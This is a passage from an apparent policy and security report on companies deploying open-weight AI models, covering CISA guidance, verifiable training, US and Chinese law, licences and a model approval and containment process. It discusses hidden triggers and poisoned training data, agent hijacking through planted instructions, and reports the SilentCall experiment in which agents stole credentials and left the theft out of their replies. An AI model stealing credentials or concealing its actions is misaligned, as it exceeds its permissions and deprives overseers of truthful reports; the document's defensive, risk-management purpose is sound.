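CISA considers open-source software in general "no more or less risky than other software", according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. CISA reasons that agencies can assess the code themselves instead of relying on a supplier's word. For ordinary packages, it suggests looking at the code and its dependencies, the project's community and how it runs the project, and whether the default settings are secure.

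CISA's guidance on open-source software handles AI separately because developers can release a model under an open-source licence without disclosing how they trained it. It advises agencies to check first whether they can see enough of the training data and training process and, if they can't, to treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*).

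CISA has held much the same view since 2024. In a post for the agency that year, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, Cable and Black wrote that users of a model with undisclosed training data have a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate its flaws. Black, who has since left CISA, told CyberScoop that the new guide was well grounded and highlighted its warnings about putting unverifiable models on sensitive networks.

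The rule sensibly depends on what a developer discloses, not on where it is based. Zingg and colleagues list Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 4, Microsoft's Phi, Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2 as models with open weights but closed data and training processes. All of them would get the stricter treatment, which seems right, but it means the rule can't help a company choose between them.

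Open-weight models are only partly comparable to proprietary software. A company that buys a proprietary program usually gets a contract, support and security fixes, while a company that downloads weights may get none of these. But it can examine the weights, run them offline and keep them unchanged, which few software suppliers allow. The label "proprietary" is best understood as a warning not to treat a model as more open than it is.

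### The case that openness improves security

Three days before CISA's guide came out, the Linux Foundation, in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), argued that openness is "a security posture, not a liability". The foundation supports many of the largest open-source projects. It makes three security arguments:

- Outsiders can examine an open model, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. A closed model can fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects.
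- Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. The foundation cites an attack on Hugging Face in which, it says, the defenders could not use closed models for the response and relied on open ones.
- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The foundation also concedes that nobody can control weights after release, that modified copies are hard to trace, and that openness "does not guarantee trust". It published the article when it joined an alliance with Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and others that release open models, so its members have a commercial interest in the argument.

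The first argument is well supported when it comes to finding problems. CrowdStrike and CAISI could test DeepSeek's weights without the company's permission, and trigger scanners also need the weights. Zingg and colleagues, who are sceptical about openness, acknowledge that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models comes from work on open ones.

Finding a flaw improves security only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. Open-source software has good ways of doing both, which open-weight models lack. Attackers also get the same access as researchers. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks designed with knowledge of the weights are highly effective and can beat the best attacks that use only a model's answers, and they conclude that openness currently favours the attacker.

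Part of that conclusion concerns harm to the public. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack will never install a safer version, and nobody can make them. But a company deploying the model wants the fix and can put its own filters around the model, so for the company the balance is less one-sided than Zingg and colleagues' overall conclusion suggests.

The foundation claims more than the Hugging Face incident supports. The incident shows that having an open model available helps a security team in an emergency, but not that the model was free of hidden flaws.

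People still argue about openness even for ordinary code. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of flaws. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), NHS England closed some of its code repositories, and UK government guidance has since reaffirmed that public-sector code should be open by default.

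CISA and the Linux Foundation disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they make different comparisons. An open-weight model gives a company more control and more ways to test than a closed online service does, and a company choosing between two models needs that comparison. A company deciding whether its software approval process covers models needs the comparison with an open-source library, which gives much more assurance about its contents than an open-weight model does.

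### How far fully open models close the gap

Fully open models come with their training data and code. Zingg and colleagues count Ai2's Olmo, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among them, although Nvidia withholds data it has no right to redistribute. Fully open models are no longer only small research models. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter version, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026) mentions an open project that was training a 535-billion-parameter model in October 2026.

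If a developer publishes a model's training data, outsiders can search it for a phrase they suspect is a trigger and read the documents that contain it. They can also check whether the data includes questions from a benchmark that the model does well on. Ai2 says that users can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to its training data.

Inspecting a model's training data works best for someone who already knows what to look for. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions look like any others, and Zingg and colleagues doubt that people or automated tools can currently inspect the largest models' data in enough depth. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages may have changed since training.

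Other models may also have generated part of the training data, as they did for much of Nemotron 3's later mathematics and coding material. A fully open model may therefore inherit traits from a model whose training nobody can inspect.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the developer used the data it published. A developer could release a clean dataset and train on a slightly different one. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents the first language model that lets outsiders check this. The team, from the company Gensyn, fixed the order of every calculation so that different kinds of computer give exactly the same result. Anyone can download the model's state at some point in training, repeat the next step on their own machine, and compare the result with the published record.

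Nobody can repeat the whole run on one machine, so the scheme relies on many volunteers each checking a few steps. The run processed 400 billion tokens at about 4.7 million per step, or roughly 85,000 steps. If the developer had falsified 100 of them, an auditor checking 1,000 at random would have about a 70% chance of catching at least one. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be about 1%. A single step has room for 250 poisoned documents, although nobody has shown that a trigger would take hold if the model saw them all at once. A firm guarantee therefore requires volunteers to check nearly every step.

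Training with this method took about five times as long as it would have with standard software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used for a model of similar size, and Open-1B scored lower on benchmarks. The model has 1.6 billion parameters, and the audit covers only the first stage of training, not the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

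Methods that need less computation give less certainty about how a model was trained. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that combines quick measurements of the model's behaviour during training with occasional repeats of individual steps, tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters. A developer can also train the model inside a protected part of the processor, which signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. The company then has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, but a company that buys a fine-tuned model from a supplier could eventually ask for such a record.

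If the lab behind Tern-30B had published its training data, investigators who knew the bank's name could have searched the data for it, found the 1,000 examples and seen which source they came from. The lab could then have retrained the model without those examples. The investigators would still have had to trust that the published data was what the lab had used.

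## Law, licences and the supply of future versions

A company that has verified a model's files and thoroughly tested its behaviour may still have to stop using it because of a law, a contract or a licence. These risks depend on who developed the model and which governments have power over that developer.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to help with state intelligence work as the law provides, and to keep its secrets. Intelligence agencies may also demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant organisation or citizen (translation by China Justice Observer, a legal information site). The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* points out that the law does not name the agencies that have these powers.

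An agency could use the law to demand data that a developer already holds, such as prompts from its online service, and customers can't count on the developer to refuse. The developer would have little data to hand over about a company that runs the model itself.

An agency could also press a developer to change a model before release, for example by training in a hidden trigger. Self-hosting wouldn't protect against this, because the company would download the altered weights. The duty to assist is broad enough to cover such a request, though the law doesn't mention AI models. There is no public evidence that an agency has made such a request, but the secrecy rule means outsiders might never hear about one. If an agency didn't act before one release, it would have to wait for the next.

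Developers elsewhere face legal demands too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls, even if stored abroad. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone. Apple publicly refused and fought the order in court, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. Some American orders also come with secrecy rules, but a Chinese developer would find it much harder to resist as Apple did.

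### What US law already restricts

No federal law in force in early December 2026 appears to stop an ordinary private company from running a Chinese open-weight model for its own commercial work. Bot Mutiny reviewed the first 20 pages of the 50-page report by the House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. In those pages, the committees did not allege that any of the three companies broke a law.

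Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, part of a yearly series of laws that set military policy, bans certain AI from the Pentagon and its contractors. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Section 6604 gives similar instructions to the Director of National Intelligence.

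The ban clearly covers DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. Summaries of the law disagree about other developers:

- AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, defines "covered artificial intelligence" as AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and entities associated with High Flyer. It puts other companies in a separate category, "covered artificial intelligence companies".
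- WilmerHale describes the ban as covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* does the same.
- Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) also includes companies on several US government lists. One is the list of Chinese military companies, to which the US added Alibaba in June 2026, as Frontado reported in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026).

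On the wider reading, a defence contractor could not use Qwen, Kimi or GLM on a Pentagon contract. Freshfields expects that contractors, and even their subcontractors and suppliers, will have to certify that they comply. A false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, so a contractor should assume the wider reading until the Pentagon confirms otherwise.

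The ban covers self-hosted models too, because it depends on who developed the model, not where it runs. According to Freshfields, it also extends to "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, but nobody yet knows how broadly this applies. It is unclear, for example, whether the ban covers a DeepSeek model that an American firm has fine-tuned and renamed.

### The Entity List and downloading weights

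In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several related companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, these companies advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Supplying them with anything that US export law covers requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse.

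The list restricts what goes to Zhipu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) confirm that a listing does not prohibit purchases from a listed company and that the bureau has no authority over imports. The FAQs don't mention model weights, but the same reasoning should apply, since the weights go from Zhipu to the company downloading them.

A retailer that runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 should therefore be more careful about what it sends to Zhipu. Giving Zhipu's engineers private source code to help them fix a fault might count as an export that needs a licence. The bureau also treats any transaction with a listed company as a red flag, so a lawyer should review a paid support contract even if it is legal.

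Other Chinese developers have a different status:

- **DeepSeek.** A US government panel approved adding it to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) in June.
- **Alibaba.** Commerce listed one of its Singapore subsidiaries in November over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The action concerned chips, not the Qwen models.

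### Bills and unused powers

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2025, would go further and stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries. MeriTalk reported that agencies could seek approval for exceptions, and SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* gives research and counterterrorism as examples. The House committees were still recommending a ban across federal systems in November 2026, which suggests that none was in force.

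A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga targets developers that copy American models. They could be placed on the Commerce Department's blacklist or sanctioned under emergency economic powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star reported in September in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

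The defence act for 2027 was also unfinished in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for tools that automatically manage data security in AI systems. Contractors have reason to read the final text closely, because Congress used earlier defence acts for its bans on Huawei equipment and DeepSeek. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

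Commerce could also act without a new law. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes an existing programme under which the department could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models. Commerce used these powers in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. A company that tracks only bills in Congress could therefore miss a new restriction.

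| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a self-hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | In force | Bars DeepSeek, and possibly all Chinese models, from defence contract work |
| Zhipu's Entity List entry | In force | Restricts what the company sends to Zhipu, not downloads |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | Would restrict federal agencies |
| Huizenga's bill | Proposed | Could make dealing with a sanctioned developer illegal |
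| Commerce ban on hosting Chinese models | Possible under existing powers | Could force companies to stop using some models |

### What the House committees recommended

The committees' November report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is binding. Three would directly affect companies that deploy models.

The committees want to keep Chinese models out of all federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process. This would extend the defence rule to, for example, a consultancy that writes reports for the agriculture department. They also want to bar the models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. An electricity company might still be able to use Qwen to draft customer letters but not to help run the grid, depending on how Congress defined "high-risk". Finally, they recommend a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, as Smalley reported in *US companies' use of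 Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees argue that the models will be harder to remove because renamed copies are harder to trace.

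This is a good argument for provenance records, which would have let Cursor's customers know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Unlike a ban based on nationality, these records would also help with a flawed American model. The argument is weaker on cost, because replacing a model requires no physical work on phone masts, and DoorDash estimates that even its hardest case would take up to six months.

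A ban would also be hard to enforce. Just Security points out that it can't recall weights that companies already have. The line between critical and ordinary use can also shift, because code that a start-up writes today may later end up with a defence contractor.

### The First Amendment

Opponents of a ban could argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing or downloading weights as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Together these cases suggest that Americans have some right to receive foreign code.

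The law is unsettled on whether a model's weights count as speech. A court might treat them more like a machine part, because people cannot read them as they read source code. But researchers do study weights and publish what they find, which is an argument for treating them as speech.

The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court relied on the risk that China could obtain data on 170 million American users. That reasoning would fit a ban on DeepSeek's online service much better than a ban on self-hosted weights, which don't send prompts to the developer.

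The strength of the objection depends on the recommendation. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, so a rule for federal contracts would probably survive. A rule about software that controls a power station looks like ordinary safety regulation. A general ban on downloading or sharing weights would be the easiest to challenge.

Sanctions raise a related problem because the emergency powers law behind one part of Huizenga's bill exempts "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, and someone would probably argue that it also covers published weights.

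### Testing before banning

An article in Just Security argues for publishing test results and security standards before restricting models. The government would test how vulnerable each model is to agent hijacking and jailbreaks, whether it contains backdoors, and how closely its output follows a foreign government's political line. The same thresholds would apply to American and foreign models. Regular government testing would cost about $60 million a year, according to the article.

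The standards would be voluntary at first, but contracts could make them binding. The US standards agency NIST published SP 800-171 as guidance on protecting sensitive government information, and it later became a condition of defence contracts. Cloud providers and large customers could likewise write standards for AI models into their contracts before the government required them.

Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from the UK AI Security Institute, which worked jointly with the US. Just Security cites this as evidence that allied governments can test a new model and publish the results within days. It also argues that joint results make it harder for Beijing to dismiss later restrictions as American protectionism.

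The article lists backdoors among the things that testers can measure, but current scanners find only some kinds, and nobody has shown that they work on the largest models. A certificate could therefore give reasonable evidence about hijacking but very little about backdoors. A government might still prefer to exclude developers it doesn't trust from the most sensitive systems. For ordinary business use, tests that apply to every developer would give a company much more information than a list of banned countries.

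### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the American companies' terms of use (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

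A bank does not agree to those terms by downloading Alibaba's Qwen, so it is not responsible for Alibaba's breach of them. The agencies address their main recommendations to American AI companies, not to businesses that use Chinese models.

An American lab could conceivably bring a trade-secret claim. US law can hold someone liable for using a secret if they had reason to know that another party obtained it improperly, and a public advisory makes it harder to claim ignorance. But the lab would first have to show that the answers its model gave to customers were secrets, which looks difficult.

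The larger risk is that the US government punishes the developer. Just Security reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions over distillation. Full Treasury sanctions are much stricter than the Entity List and generally bar Americans from doing any business with the sanctioned developer. A company with a paid licence or support contract might have to end it at short notice. Investors and customers may also ask about models from the six named developers, even where using them is legal.

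### Licences for large commercial users

Each open-weight model comes with a licence, and some licences treat large companies differently. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that offer models as a service and have total annual revenue above $20 million need a "separate agreement" with Moonshot before commercial use, according to Just Security.

The condition would probably not affect a supermarket chain that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff, however large its revenue, because the chain is not selling access to a model. A cloud host that offers Kimi K3 to customers clearly needs an agreement, and those customers may never see its terms. It is less clear whether a software company that sells a writing assistant built on Kimi K3 needs one, so the company should have a lawyer read the exact definition.

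Moonshot's terms used to be lighter. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A company that budgeted around K2's terms could end up paying more than it expected for K3.

American developers set conditions as well. Meta's Llama licences require a separate agreement from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The Llama 4 licence does not give companies based in the European Union the right to use the model.

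Releasing a new version under a different licence does not normally change the licence on earlier versions. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that Alibaba has used for many Qwen models, grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence. Rights under custom licences can be less secure. Meta can end a company's Llama licence if the company breaks its terms, and the company must then stop using the model and delete it, even though the files would still work. A company should keep a copy of the licence with the weights, since the text on the model's page can change.

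### When the next version may not arrive

The Chinese and US governments can both interrupt the supply of new models. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, and China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

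The exemption protects models that companies already have. An unreleased model isn't public, so the government could gain a say over whether its weights leave China. The rules are still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If Beijing restricted a future Qwen model, a foreign company might be able to use it only through Alibaba's online service. The company would then lose the privacy of self-hosting.

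A US rule could also slow development. Since November 19, 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get around limits on importing Nvidia chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

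A developer can also choose to stop publishing weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

| Event | The copy already in use | The next version |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops publishing weights | Keeps working under its existing licence | Available only as an online service, if at all |
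| The developer changes its licence | Old terms normally still apply | May need a paid agreement |
| Beijing refuses an export licence | Keeps working | Not available to download |
| The developer loses access to chips | Keeps working | Arrives later or is less capable |
| Washington sanctions the developer | Files keep working, but payments and support may have to stop | May be illegal to license |
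| Washington bans the model for certain work | The company must stop using it for that work | The same |

In the first four cases, the company has time to choose a replacement, because the old model falls behind newer ones but does not get worse. A legal ban leaves less time, because the company may have to switch by a fixed date even though the model still works.

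## How companies assess, approve and contain a model

Few companies publish their rules for approving open-weight models. The most detailed public account comes from the House committees' investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The House Homeland Security Committee says the investigation drew on company documents, written answers and internal evaluation records.

### What companies have disclosed

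Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If one summary in 1,000 left out something important, staff would receive about 250 bad summaries a day, so even a good model needs people or software to catch its mistakes.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses many more models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, IANS reported, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash defines "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. DoorDash said it could move most of these uses to another model almost immediately, but that one model built into a larger system could take up to six months to replace.

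A cost threshold would be a poor way to decide which models need a security review, though it is a simple way to answer a question from Congress. At GLM-5.2's list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, $5,000 buys about 1.1 billion tokens, or more than 2 million 500-token answers, excluding the cost of prompts. An agent with access to customers' bank details could do serious damage with a few dollars' worth of tokens. Neither outlet suggests that DoorDash exempted cheaper uses from review.

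In July 2026, before the report came out, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said that an internal code-review system at the company sent harder tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this combination cost less than its previous pair of Claude models and scored higher on the company's own coding benchmark. In a letter that month, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) asked what DoorDash had tested besides coding performance and cost. The question was fair because a model can score well on a coding benchmark and still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the code it reads.

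Other companies have described their choices more briefly:

- Snowflake, a data-platform company, hosts models from DeepSeek and Zhipu itself and adds its own guardrails. Its head of security and trust, Mayank Upadhyay, uses them for fairly objective data processing and not for "cultural questions", according to Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026).
- The Singaporean bank OCBC runs open-source models on its own hardware, for security and to save money. CFOtech Asia quotes the bank's estimate that one contact-centre use would have cost $3 million in a public cloud. OCBC has 30 such uses.
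- Thomson Reuters moved some document-review work from Claude to an in-house model based on Qwen, and the legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. Both examples come from Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*.
- The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase used Chinese open-weight models to keep its AI costs flat, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026).
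- Microsoft was considering a secured version of DeepSeek V4, hosted on its own cloud, for an assistant in its office software, Axios' *Open-source AI pits cost against security* (2026) reported in June.

Public refusals are harder to find. Security concerns deterred the phone company AT&T, according to Newsquawk's *US companies are increasingly adopting open-weight Chinese AI models*, which summarises a Washington Post report. Companies that reject a model have little reason to announce it, so the public examples probably make approval look more common than it is. These examples also contain much more information about cost than about testing, and none gives the failure rate at which the company would have rejected the model.

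### What government guidance asks for

The main international guidance on AI supply chains comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which updated it in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined in publishing it. It asks a company that uses outside models to:

- keep bills of materials for its AI systems and ordinary software
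- prefer reputable sources, and file formats that cannot run code
- verify hashes and signatures
- test a model before use and periodically afterwards
- keep a registry of the exact versions it has verified, tested and approved
- monitor inputs and outputs, and have an incident response plan for its AI supply chain

The guidance also recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have checked it. The same precaution makes sense for a model, though the guidance's section on models does not include it.

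Most of this guidance is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the company. It does not define a "reputable" provider. It says testing should confirm that the model behaves as expected, but not how many tests to run or how many failures are acceptable. Companies have to set their own priorities through a risk assessment. This lets a hospital and a games studio set the different thresholds they need, but two similar hospitals could also follow the guidance carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

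*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an earlier document from 2024, is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. The US National Security Agency published it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the document aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, make sure known vulnerabilities have suitable mitigations, and help organisations detect and respond to attacks. It advises inspecting an imported model in a secure, separate environment before using it in the company's ordinary systems, but it also sets no threshold for passing that inspection.

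The committees' letter to DoorDash is in some ways a more practical checklist than either document. The committees ask about tests for altered files, hidden triggers, insecure code, data leaks, agent hijacking, misuse of tools and hostile inputs. For each test that DoorDash skipped, they ask whether the company judged the danger irrelevant, relied on someone else's testing, accepted the risk, or dealt with it another way. A company can put those four options on its own approval form so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for a passed one.

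### An approval process

The following order puts the cheap checks first, so that a company can reject an unsuitable model before spending much on it.

1. List the models already in use. Many chief executives run Chinese models without knowing it, because their engineers and suppliers chose them on price, Axios warned in June. The company can search its code for model names, look through network records for downloads from hubs, and ask its suppliers. This yields an AI bill of materials for each system and a named person responsible for it.
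2. Describe the intended use. A page is enough to say who will use the model, what data it will read, which tools it will have, and what happens if it is wrong. The approval covers this use only. Anyone who wants to give the model a new tool or a new kind of data has to come back to this step.
3. Check the files. Someone confirms the exact version, hashes, any signature, the parent model and the licence, then scans the folder and reads any Python code and the chat template. The company keeps the list of hashes and the scan reports, including scans that failed to finish.
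4. Load the model in isolation. The test machine has no internet connection and no real passwords or customer data. Engineers record every connection the software attempts, every program it starts and every file it opens. They can expect some attempts to send usage statistics or check for a newer version. Anything else needs an explanation before the model goes further.
5. Test behaviour in the company's own setting. The test should use the same compression, chat template, inference server and tools as the real system, since each can change the answers. Staff grade ordinary work. They also plant harmless instructions in test documents, such as a request to end the answer with a particular word, and count how often the model obeys. The result is a failure rate for each kind of test, with the number of attempts behind it.
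6. Launch to a small group. Twenty employees might use the model for a month while the old process continues alongside it. The company learns how often staff correct the model on real work, which tools it tries to use and which actions the controls block.
7. Monitor it. The server checks the hashes whenever it loads the weights. Every week, engineers rerun a fixed set of prompts, because a sudden change in the answers may mean that someone has changed the template, the settings or the server. They can also plant a fake password where the agent could find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use that password, so any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. Together these give the company a dated record of how the system behaves.
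8. Rehearse a replacement. Engineers switch the system to a second approved model for a day and record how long the change took, what broke and how much quality fell.

The inventory may soon have a legal purpose too. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration. A company without an inventory would struggle to comply, particularly if a supplier had renamed a Chinese model.

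### Choosing a pass mark

A company can work out how many tests to run from the failure rate it can tolerate. If a model passes *n* independent tests in a row, the highest failure rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than about 30 tests, *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 2,000 tasks |
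|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

If checking one answer takes five minutes, 3,000 checks take 250 hours. That may be worthwhile for a system that handles insurance claims, but a company using a system to draft meeting notes would do better to tell staff to read the notes before sending them.

The calculation assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones, which is roughly achievable for ordinary errors. The calculation doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker looks for an input that succeeds. A company should therefore treat a perfect score on known attacks, like GLM-5.2's, as a minimum requirement, and limit what an agent could do after a successful attack.

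It also helps to write down the pass mark before testing starts. A team that has spent three months building a product around a model will be tempted to accept whatever failure rate it finds.

### Why replacements need a rehearsal

DoorDash's estimates show how much the effort can vary within one company. Flo Crivello, chief executive of the AI agent company Lindy, moved the whole company to DeepSeek V4 on an American host. Crivello reported savings in the millions, but the move took months and far more engineering than planned, according to Axios.

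Switching to a new model takes time because people have to redo whatever they adapted to the old one. The new model may need different instructions or format its tool calls differently, and any fine-tuning has to be repeated. A company should therefore keep the training examples as well as the fine-tuned weights, because only the examples can be used with a different model. It can also reuse the tests from step 5.

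Some companies plan from the start to avoid depending on one model or provider. Computer Weekly reports that OCBC designed its system for giving customers financial advice to work with different models, and that fixed rules outside the models restrict what the system's recommendations can draw on. An executive named Barton told the news agency AFP that the company did not want to go "all-in" with one provider in case the US sanctioned Alibaba.

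The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the week* suggests using several models, keeping an open-weight model in reserve, and holding a tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an imagined crisis. City AM's *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?* advises boards to stress-test a forced change of provider. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to switch off a model, but the company also needs a technical rehearsal to find faults such as a replacement model writing dates in a format the payment system can't read.

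### Containment and its limits

Containment means limiting the damage a model can do if the tests missed something. Most containment measures work the same way whether the cause is a hidden trigger, a hijacked agent or an ordinary mistake.

| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Egress control | Connections to addresses the company has not approved | Data sent to an approved address, and harm inside the network |
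| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Misuse while the key is valid |
| Least-privilege tools | Actions the job does not need | Harmful use of a permitted action |
| Separate networks | An attacker moving from the inference server to other systems | Text and files that users carry across |
| Review of generated code | Flaws the reviewer or scanner recognises | Subtle flaws, and code nobody reviews |
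| Logs | Nothing by themselves | Everything, though staff can find and repair the damage sooner |

Egress control should block every outside address by default and allow only those the job requires. An agent allowed to use an approved site, such as a public code-hosting service, could still publish the company's code there. A proxy, which relays the agent's requests, can allow downloads from one named project and refuse all uploads. The company should also restrict name lookups, because they reach outside servers and the name itself can carry a little data.

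A system outside the model can issue a key for a single task and cancel it 15 minutes later. A thief could use a 90-day key for 8,640 times as long. However, the agents in the SilentCall experiment stole credentials during normal work, and an attacker's software could use a fresh key within seconds. A safer design gives the agent no access to the key. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request only if the rules allow it.

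Least privilege means giving each tool only the access its job needs. The tool has to enforce the limit itself, because a hijacked model may ignore an instruction never to delete records. If the tool's database account has no permission to delete, the deletion will fail even if the model attempts it. An agent should also have no more access than the employee it is working for. Otherwise a junior clerk could ask it for salary records that the clerk is not allowed to open.

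Separate networks mainly help against bugs in the serving software. If a vLLM server could accept requests only from one gateway and could not start connections to other machines, an attacker who took it over through the 2026 video bug would find it much harder to reach the payroll system.

Code review depends on the reviewer having enough time. Someone who receives 200 generated changes a day will start approving them after a glance. Automated scanners catch familiar mistakes quickly, but they often miss errors in business logic, such as a refund that a customer can claim twice. Some companies, such as DoorDash, also use models as reviewers. Even if a reviewing model can't change code, a company that relies on it to catch flaws has to test how many it misses. Using the same model to write and review code is a weak check because it may repeat its own mistakes.

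The tools, not the agent, should write the logs. SilentCall's agents did not mention the theft in their replies, but a log kept by the upload tool would have recorded it. Companies should store the logs where the agent cannot edit them. The logs will also contain prompts and customer data, so they need as much protection as the original documents.

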